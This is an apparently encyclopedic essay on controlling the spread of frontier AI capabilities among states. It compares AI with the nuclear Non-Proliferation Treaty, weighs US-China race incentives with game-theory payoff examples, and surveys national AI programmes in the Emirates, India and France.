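# Controlling the Spread of Frontier AI Capabilities Among States

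## What proliferation means, and who holds frontier AI

In international security, proliferation means the spread or build-up of a dangerous capability. Diplomats brought the word into use for nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Governments and researchers now apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, whether or not their developers have released them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) observes that efforts to limit AI proliferation have so far consisted mostly of restrictions on the sale of advanced chips, but it extends the idea to models, algorithms and data.

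Horizontal proliferation is the spread of a capability to states that did not have it. Vertical proliferation is the growth or improvement of a capability in states that already have it. In *Proliferation of nuclear weapons*, Sidel and Levy (2007) make a similar distinction. They count a state as a horizontal case even while it is still developing the materials for a bomb, and they count both more weapons and better weapons as vertical proliferation. In AI, a South Korean laboratory catching up with the best American models would be a horizontal case, while an American laboratory training a stronger successor to its own model would be a vertical one.

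### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. The full text appears in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Everyone else joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the duties differ accordingly:

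- **Article I.** Nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
- **Article II.** Non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.
- **Article III.** Non-nuclear-weapon states accept inspection of their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). All parties agree to supply such material, and the special equipment for processing it, to those states only under the same inspection.
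- **Article IV.** All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it undertake to do so.
- **Article VI.** All parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

A state can clearly violate Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors look for signs that it has. Article VI requires states to negotiate on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspections.

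India objected to this while the treaty was still a draft. At the Geneva talks in September 1967, its delegate, V.C. Trivedi, argued that further proliferation was only the consequence of past and present proliferation, so a treaty that let the existing powers keep building weapons could not stop new powers from appearing. He complained that there was no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other", according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). By 1968, the treaty's failure to stop "vertical proliferation" was one of India's stated reasons for not joining.

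India's argument should be discounted somewhat. *NPT@50*, a study of government papers by the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, concludes that Indian officials had decided to reject the treaty before the superpowers tabled their final draft, and that they wanted to keep a weapons option open. M.A. Husain, then India's representative at the talks, privately thought the argument about vertical proliferation was hard to sustain, since most negotiating states took the treaty to be about dissemination, but he advised keeping it up to justify not signing. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. Trivedi may still have been right about what drives proliferation, but a state that complains about the leaders' arsenals may also want one of its own.

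Defenders of the nuclear powers also have a serious argument. Joseph Nye, the American political scientist, argued in the 1980s that unequal possession could be morally acceptable under certain conditions, including a purely defensive purpose and declining reliance on the weapons. He thought that either a more even spread of weapons or total disarmament would make nuclear war more likely. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), an essay that recounts this argument, disagrees, describing the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a game rigged to keep non-nuclear states subordinate. Its best evidence is the 1995 conference, where the parties had to decide whether and for how long to extend the treaty. The non-nuclear states could have made renewal conditional on disarmament, but they extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

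States without nuclear weapons have mostly refrained from acquiring them, even though the nuclear powers have not shown much restraint with their own arsenals. The reasons go well beyond Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Project Syndicate's *The Other Proliferation* counts nine nuclear-armed states, against predictions in the 1960s of 25 to 30 within twenty years, and says China, Russia and the United States are upgrading their arsenals. This record complicates the lesson Carnegie Endowment (2000) drew from the treaty's 2000 review conference, that restraint by the many depends on restraint by the few. At that conference, American officials complained that criticism of their arsenal distracted from India, Pakistan, Iran and Iraq.

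The resentment has not gone away. The parties review the treaty every five years, and the 2026 conference in New York, which ended on 22 May, was the third in a row to fail to agree on a document. The immediate dispute was over horizontal proliferation. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a line stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the drafters had dropped earlier wording that condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities.

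The older quarrel, over disarmament, lay behind that one. The five nuclear powers disagreed on much else but worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the text. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the drafters removed or weakened, including language on the urgency of disarmament, a pledge of no first use, criticism of arsenal expansion, and references to a successor to New START, the US–Russian treaty on strategic weapons that expired in February 2026. The American representative accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Six non-nuclear states, led by Ireland, said they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers they were wrong to assume that other states would keep their promises while the nuclear powers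 neglected their own.

The conference president singled out the Iran paragraph as a very important reason for the impasse, so Article VI does not fully explain the failure, and the treaty remains in force regardless. The history suggests that a vague promise of restraint by the leading states can help bring other states into a similar bargain over AI, and that those states will then raise the promise at every review.

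### What goes into a frontier model

To build a frontier model, a developer needs chips, data, methods and researchers. Tens of thousands of chips work together in data centres, supplying the processing power known as compute. The data include text, code, images and, increasingly, worked problems with graded answers. The methods are the algorithms and engineering techniques that turn data and compute into a capable model, and companies keep many of them secret. The researchers know how to make all this work at scale, and much of what they know is not written down. Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but data and methods are harder to control because they travel as files or in people's heads.

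Developers create a model by training it. They start with a vast set of more or less random numbers, have the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch of errors. Later rounds reward the model for solving problems and following instructions. The final numbers are called the model's weights. In practice the weights are the model, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy, run and modify it.

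Inference is running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a frontier model occupies a huge cluster of chips for weeks or months. One copy of the trained model runs on a tiny fraction of those chips, although serving hundreds of millions of users takes a great many in total. A state that obtains the weights therefore skips the most expensive step and needs only enough chips for its intended uses.

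### Leading and aspiring states

The United States and China lead in frontier AI in late 2026. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts them far ahead of everyone else. A chart that Poleg draws from Epoch's data shows that they account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. A web summary of the same survey, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Both counts rank the United States ahead of China, but the number of models is a rough guide to capability.

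The United States leads in computing power, while China is close or ahead in research. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of European and global capacity, estimates China's share of AI compute at around 11 per cent. China leads in publications, citations and patent grants, and Stanford HAI found that it produced 41 of the hundred most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Chinese developers have come within months of the best American models using far fewer chips.

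The American government itself holds little frontier AI. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT owned their warheads and could promise not to hand them over, whereas a government that made the same promise about AI would be making it on behalf of private firms with customers abroad.

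Aspiring states seek frontier capability, or assured access to it, but cannot yet build it alone. South Korea is the nearest to the leaders on the Stanford count. Others are trying to gain capability or access by investing in data centres, whose size the industry measures by their electricity supply. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts in announced projects of a gigawatt or more across the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, which is more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for the whole of Europe by 2031. The Emirates alone plans a 5-gigawatt site. Some of these projects will probably never be built. A data centre in the Gulf may also run an American company's models for that company's customers, which gives the host some leverage and perhaps privileged access, but no model of its own.

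Many states want more than that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* describes AI sovereignty as a central theme of government action in 2025, and more than half of the national AI strategies adopted that year came from developing countries new to the field. Taiwan fits neither category well because it trains no frontier models, but one company there makes almost all of the leading AI chips.

### Where AI departs from the nuclear pattern

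An extra American warhead does not make it technically easier for another country to build a bomb. Spies can steal designs, as Soviet agents did from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. Trivedi's claim that existing arsenals cause new ones was a political one, that states build weapons because others refuse to stop.

AI adds technical ways for a capability to spread. Suppose an American company trains a model far more capable than any other. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole capability at once. If the company publishes the weights, as some developers do, every state has them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts this easy spread with fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. Even if the company guards the weights and only sells access, a rival can gain part of the capability by training on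 the model's answers, a technique known as distillation. A model that is good at AI research also helps whoever can use it to build the next one, which is why *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* treats the spread of such systems as a separate danger.

Vertical growth in AI therefore contributes to horizontal spread, because each advance at the frontier raises the level of what others can copy. A limit on the leaders would also slow everyone who learns from them. The leaders do benefit from the fact that leaked technology goes out of date. A state that stole last year's weights does not have this year's frontier models, and it will have to steal again to keep up unless it can train its own.

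The NPT's drafters could also draw a fairly clear line, because a nuclear test is a public event that a state has either carried out or not, and they could attach a date to it. (Even this was imperfect, since Israel has never openly tested.) AI has no equivalent event, because capability rises gradually and unevenly across tasks. Evaluators cannot at present establish an upper limit on what a given model can do, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges, and a model may do more once someone gives it better tools or a little further training. Any threshold in an AI agreement would have to rest on a proxy, such as training compute, and the drafters would have to keep revising it. "Leading" and "aspiring" are therefore relative labels, and a state that matched the best models of 2025 could still be an aspiring state in 2026.

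### How far the analogy goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the standard objections. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device. Software is hard to detect, private firms do most of the development, and AI advances faster than institutions adapt. Governments also do not agree on the danger the way many did after Hiroshima. The popular comparison between chips and uranium is imperfect too, since chips are not radioactive and are harder to find, and nuclear technology has no equivalent to the release of a trained model's weights.

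The general-purpose objection seems the most damaging to proposals that copy the NPT's structure. The treaty's ban on non-nuclear-weapon states acquiring nuclear weapons (Article II) can coexist with the right to peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) because a power reactor is not a bomb, and inspectors can track the material that would turn a civil programme into a weapons programme. With AI, a state may use the same model weights to write hospital software and to look for flaws in an enemy's network, so it cannot easily accept a ban on the capability and keep a full right to its civil use.

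Another difference is a reason for less alarm. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that an armed force gains an advantage from AI only after building it into its training, doctrine and routines. If so, acquiring a frontier model does not by itself give a state frontier military power. This is probably less true of cyber-offence, where a small team with a strong model can do a lot.

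Hatz nonetheless defends the comparison, arguing that many of its uses don't require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary and warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Any AI agreement drafted by the leading states will meet the same suspicion. Some of the works in the review are also hopeful about mechanisms, and one argues that verifying AI agreements could become manageable if it focused on chips. Hatz's defence is persuasive for the vocabulary and the warnings but weaker for borrowed institutions. Most of the reviewed studies on an "IAEA for AI" stress how badly inspection of nuclear material would carry over to fast-changing software. And because there is only one nuclear history, nobody can say which of its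 features determined the outcome.

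## Working out why leaders resist limits and others seek the capability

A government will accept a limit on its frontier AI if it expects to do better with the limit than without it. For the United States and China, that depends on how much a lead is worth and whether each believes the other would keep its word. Most states seeking the capability have a more basic worry about whether they can rely on a technology that someone else controls.

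### What the leaders would give up

On 26 September 2026, after a three-day summit with China's leader Xi Jinping, Donald Trump told reporters in Washington that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also records his reason for not sharing the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Trump put the American lead at a year or a year and a half, and said that some people put it at two. In refusing both to slow down and to share, he treated the lead as something the United States would be foolish to give up. The public evidence points to a shorter gap, since Chinese developers had come within months of the best American models, but what matters for bargaining is how large the president believes the lead to be.

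In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) list what a country might gain by being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The gains include influence over standards, new markets, diplomatic leverage and military advantage. Most of these shrink once a rival catches up, so a limit can hurt the leader even if nobody cheats. If two states agree to stop at the same level of capability, a state that was a year ahead loses that lead, while the other gives up very little. A ceiling on training compute would also restrict the United States in the area where it is strongest.

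American officials also expect cheating. David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, said in September 2026 that Washington could have checked Soviet promises during the Cold War, but that with Chinese promises about AI, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Whether the US could verify an agreement would depend on what it covered, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than a better training algorithm.

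Companies have their own reasons to move quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, argues that neither firm could slow down alone without falling behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call for a slower pace that month, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI voiced support. Share prices fell sharply on the news, and Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia objected. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also want the United States to protect its lead. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that these competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

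A general limit on frontier models would also restrict military programmes, whether or not its drafters intended that. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the algorithms that manage a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of drones.

Some people who accept the need for an eventual deal still want the United States to pull further ahead first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argued that once it is clear the American side will win, Washington should offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a non-proliferation regime. He expected China to accept because it would have no better option.

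The argument is partly right, because a state with nothing to trade rarely gets a good agreement. But it assumes that China will do nothing while its position gets worse. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also wants Washington to have a credible threat, but thinks China will refuse any deal that makes it permanently second. In the formal model in *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft on trading technology for restraint, such trades can work when the gap between the parties is neither too small nor too large. That result doesn't support lengthening a lead without limit. A very large gap plausibly prevents a trade because the leader has little to fear from the other side, and so little reason to give it technology in return for restraint. An essay in Lawfare goes further, arguing that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because the two powers would then reach transformative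 AI at about the same time and the balance between them would survive.

### China's stated position

China's official documents combine ambition with a demand for equal treatment. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In a position paper on military AI submitted to a United Nations arms conference in 2021, China asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi announced in October 2023, says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and unilateral measures that cut countries off from the supply chain, and calls for AI to stay under human control.

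None of these documents sets a ceiling on China's own models. Together, they suit a state that is in second place and has many potential customers in the developing world. If Washington accepted the principle of equal rights, it would have to end its chip controls. The appeal against absolute military advantage would restrain the leader more than the follower. China's government may still believe in these principles, even though they serve its interests.

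When American executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Chinese officials dismissed the idea as a delaying tactic by the American AI giants, according to *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, a commentary on AI's "prisoner's dilemma" in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. It also reports that Xi had warned of loss of control that July and called for early detection of dangerous behaviour and international rules on advanced AI. A commentary in China-US Focus makes another version of the Chinese complaint, blaming American policy for shifting from slowing AI development to accelerating it under Trump. Each government therefore says it would welcome safety but accuses the other of using safety, or the race, to get ahead.

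The United States and China are also behaving as if they fear each other's models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American officials using export controls to decide who may use the strongest American models, partly because they suspect Chinese entities would use the models to attack American infrastructure. China was moving towards a similar system, with its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. MacCarthy attributes this to parallel fears of American attacks.

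### Why other states want their own

Governments outside the two leading countries justify national AI programmes on grounds of security, economic growth, prestige and protection against being cut off. The last reason has become more persuasive because, after the events that MacCarthy describes, the risk is no longer hypothetical. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries run on an American model depends on a licensing decision in Washington.

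The United Arab Emirates has used its wealth to pursue AI, which it hoped would make it more independent. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and later adopted a national strategy that runs to 2031, as part of a longer effort to prepare for an economy with less oil. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi released its own family of open-weight models, called Falcon, in 2023. But the country's planned giant data-centre site depends on American chips and partners, and its reliance on American technology has forced it to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. In December 2023 the head of G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, said that the company would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American technology.

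India seeks the capability partly because of an old grievance. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India the advanced Cray supercomputer it wanted, out of concern about weapons work. India set up a state computing centre in 1988 and had its own parallel supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, by 1991. Indian officials still tell this story to show the value of self-reliance. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion), to provide subsidised chips to researchers and start-ups and to support models built in India. Growth and language matter as much as security, since hundreds of millions of potential users speak languages that American companies have served less well than English. The budget is much less than a single American company spends on data centres in a month, so the mission can build expertise and give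 India some protection against being cut off from foreign technology, but it cannot bring India to the frontier.

France's desire for autonomy predates AI. Charles de Gaulle built a French nuclear force partly because he doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in planned investment, mostly private, and promoted Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, as a European alternative to the American companies. France has plentiful nuclear electricity, but much of the money was to come from the United Arab Emirates and a Canadian investor, and the chips are still mostly American designs made in Taiwan.

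The governments behind these programmes would probably accept dependence on foreign models if they trusted the supply, and none appears to be rushing to build a weapon. This makes them easier to bargain with than a state that wanted a bomb. But controls that make the supply look less certain give them another reason to build their own models. Any offer from the leading states must first address these governments' fear of being cut off.

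### A worked example of the race

Game theory distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. A state may want to hold back but fear that its rival won't, or it may prefer to race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

In an illustrative game, two states each choose either to limit their frontier AI or to build as fast as they can, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and the game is the same for the other.

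| | The other state limits | The other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| **This state limits** | 3 | 0 |
| **This state builds** | 2 | 1 |

Each state does best if both limit. But a state that limits alone gets nothing, so a state that expects the other to build should build too. "Everyone limits" and "everyone builds" are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, an assurance game or a trust dilemma. In the original story, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Babic and Wong (2026) argue that competition between the United States and China is a stag hunt, in which the "stag" includes avoiding mistakes such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other.

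Let *p* be the probability this state assigns to the other complying. On average, limiting is worth 3*p* and building is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Limiting is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, which means *p* > 1/2. Wagman (2026) likewise argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

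Now suppose one state is ahead and expects to do well in an open race, so it gets 2 rather than 1 when both build. Building is then worth 2 to it whatever the other does, so limiting is better only when 3*p* is greater than 2. Its threshold for *p* rises to 2/3, while the follower's stays at 1/2. The leader therefore needs more reassurance than the follower before it will sign, although it has less to fear from a race.

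Other worries also change the threshold. If a state thinks that limiting alone would leave it at its rival's mercy, and scores that outcome at −3 instead of 0, it should limit only when *p* is above 4/5. If it thinks that any race endangers everyone, the threshold falls. Subtracting two points from every outcome in which at least one state builds lowers the threshold to 1/4 for the original state and 2/5 for the leader. Much of the public argument about AI risk is therefore in effect about this threshold, since fear of the rival raises it and fear of the technology lowers it.

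The original table becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a state that builds alone gets 4, more than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. Building is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is greater than the 3*p* from restraint for every value of *p*. Even a state certain that the other will comply does better by exploiting that restraint than by matching it, so both build and get 1 when both could have had 3. Inspectors can solve a trust dilemma by showing each side that the other is complying, but in a prisoner's dilemma a violation must also bring a penalty large enough to cancel the gain.

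### Is the race self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, is a trust dilemma. Their opponents, who want the United States to race, assume that the first state to get superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and ask what else would follow from them.

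Racing to build superintelligence risks war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. The racing state could avoid this danger only if its rivals hadn't noticed the stakes, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they might win. But if rivals hadn't noticed the stakes, there would be little reason to race, and the data centres required are so large that secrecy is unlikely. If rivals thought they might win, the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety. Spying by rivals doesn't help the racing state either, because stealing the work would erase its lead and failing to steal it would give them more reason to attack.

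Even if the project survives that, its engineers may not be able to control the system. Gaining an advantage before anyone can respond requires very fast progress, which would leave them the least time to make sure they can control it. If they do control it, whoever runs it holds a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive an American victory. They conclude that each state would prefer that neither build such a system, and will race only if it thinks the other is racing.

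Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough, and their sample payoffs support this. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But an earlier example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too. (The example leaves out war and the damage to democracy, which would lower the required confidence.) The conclusion that loose verification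 is good enough depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured.

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues turns this into a formal objection. Two countries each choose a careful pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the other gets a smaller amount, *B*, and if either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in expectation and loses *c*.

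If the gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both governments accelerate. If *c* is larger, it is a coordination game in which mutual care is also stable. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter. The gain is then 2, and which game the two governments are in depends on whether they put the shared danger above or below 2. Katzke and Futerman in effect assume a very large *c*. Someone who thinks engineers will solve the safety problems in time can accept their logic and still want to race.

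In the RAND model, mutual acceleration stays stable even when *c* is large. Once one country has accelerated, both will bear *c* anyway, so the other gains nothing by staying careful. This is bleak but realistic, because an accident in one country may also harm others.

Cooperation also depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and they earn ordinary commercial returns along the way. If the careful path earns better returns, cooperation can hold even when the final prize tempts both countries to cheat, provided that AGI is far off. For example, if the gain from cheating exceeds *c* by 1 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the careful path has to earn only about 0.11 more per round than cheating. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 1 more. The companies' behaviour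 suggests that speed is currently more profitable than care, so this route to cooperation looks weak.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a later model in which states can cheat in secret, also finds that restraint weakens as AGI seems closer, because little time remains to punish a violator. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating in the model, but a state that would cheat purely to be first is deterred only if it expects to be caught. A government that lacks a clear view of its own AI industry can't prove to anyone that it is complying. On this account, states need domestic compute registers and data centre audits before they can reach a foreign agreement, and the state with more to lose from transparency sets the limit on what both can agree.

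AI may not give any state a decisive advantage. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in a single strike, because the attacker could not test the attack in advance and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, the strongest argument for racing fails, as does much of the argument that racing leads to war. But Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. Mueller compares a China facing decisive defeat in AI to Japan in 1941, which began a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) concludes that even if AI could never shift the balance of power that far, the United States would be safer if it could show that it would not use AI to threaten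 other nations' survival.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, makes a case for speed that doesn't depend on winning. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage answers that speed leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and Trump's remarks suggest that a leader who wants speed may refuse openness.

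Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, contend that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This claim is broader than Katzke and Futerman's in *The Manhattan Trap*, and harder to defend. Katzke and Futerman limit their claim to superintelligence and concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They also note that the dominant American aim is a general technological lead, which is different from a rush to build superintelligence. Frontier models in 2026 generate revenue, write software and help armies plan, and a state that builds one while its rival abstains gets all of these benefits. For such models, the payoff to building alone could easily exceed the payoff to mutual restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

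*The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven) seems right in its more cautious claim that a pause serves a state's own interest under some conditions, and whether those conditions hold now is a separate question. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests where they might hold first. Root starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, then adds breakthrough weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating dangers such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation, and the cooperation supports non-proliferation. Two rivals that can't agree to limit themselves may therefore still agree to keep the capability from other states.

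### How the nuclear powers came to act together

Something like that happened with nuclear weapons. Scholars have usually explained the Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed their monopoly on everyone else, or as a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) use a game-theoretic model in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* to argue that each explanation is incomplete without the other.

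In Coe and Vaynman's account, most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers to a world with many, and would go without the bomb if others did. A few wanted it regardless, and unless someone stopped them, the rest would lose their reason to comply. Coercing them was a heavy burden, which the superpowers could bear only because there were few such states. Each superpower also had to trust the other to do its share. If the United States punished a friend for seeking the bomb while the Soviet Union helped its own friends to get one, the United States would bear the burden of enforcement while the Soviet Union benefited. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted against the interests of particular states.

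Through the 1950s and into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in helping selected allies with their nuclear programs. According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers changed their minds because newly nuclear allies caused them trouble, as France did within NATO and China did in its quarrel with Moscow.

They tested the theory against diplomatic records, which showed the superpowers pressing reluctant states to join the treaty, responding to suspicious activity and declining to support states that sought the bomb. They also assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when a state failed to join the treaty or broke it, and the reactions matched the theory's predictions. They infer that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation, whereas earlier studies had found little effect. This inference depends on the model, because the data cover what the superpowers did, and nobody can observe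 how many states would have built bombs without the treaty.

Historians accepted that the collusion happened more readily than they accepted the explanation for it. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti agrees that the evidence of collusion is abundant but doubts that French and Chinese behaviour caused it. Nuti gives more weight to the Soviet Union reaching rough nuclear parity. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, both superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe, and for Moscow this meant above all keeping the bomb from West Germany. Nuti also objects that the theory divides the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states, ignoring the cases in between and the chronology.

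Soviet policy towards India shows why the dates matter. Indian criticism of the treaty annoyed Moscow in 1967 and 1968 because it might encourage West Germany to stay out. By the time India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed, India was a useful counterweight to China, and Moscow did not criticise the test. The United States made similar exceptions for Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another historian in the forum, asks how the theory accounts for earlier cooperation, such as the creation of the IAEA in the 1950s and the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. These criticisms weaken the claim about causes more than the claim about structure, because the regime could still need both enforcers and volunteers even if enforcement was selective.

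### Which of those conditions hold for AI

The leaders have less shared interest in stopping the spread of AI than the superpowers had in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons by 1968. Chinese companies have won users around the world by publishing cheap open-weight models, and in September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called for more American open-source models to counter them, the Associated Press reported. Each leader is supplying AI to its friends to keep them from turning to the other. This resembles the 1950s, when the superpowers still thought that selective proliferation would benefit them.

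If China closes its strongest models, as MacCarthy expects, both leaders will be withholding their best systems from most of the world. They would be acting out of fear of each other, but the effect on a third country would be much the same as if they had agreed to limit access.

If Coe and Vaynman are right about the history, the leaders will collude after some other state's AI, perhaps an ally's, has caused trouble for both. If Nuti is right, they will collude when both feel equally exposed. A president who believes his country is a year or more ahead doesn't feel that exposed. Neither condition was clearly present in late 2026, and the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on at their summit is at most a beginning. The nuclear precedent is also weakening. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that rivalry among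 the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that held the treaty together. It also remains unsettled whether China would want to collude with Washington as the Soviet Union had, a question raised in the 2017 forum by Julia Macdonald, a political scientist who found Coe and Vaynman's model persuasive.

Coercion is more feasible. The United States has power over states that need advanced chips, as the Emirates' break with Chinese hardware shows. Unlike in the nuclear case, it has this power without China's help. But a state under American pressure can turn to Chinese models, which revives the old problem that one leader makes sacrifices while the other gains.

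Vaynman and Volpe, in the 2025 collection, propose a cartel that includes companies as well as states. Its members would set standards, such as distinct hardware or safety protocols, that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from rich markets. Unlike the nuclear model, the proposal accounts for who owns the technology. It would make military uses easier to see, which could support later limits, but it would not keep frontier capability from anyone. It also has a political problem, because Sacks has mocked the American companies' call for a slowdown as a pretext for forming a cartel, and Chinese officials have described the call as a trick to hold China back.

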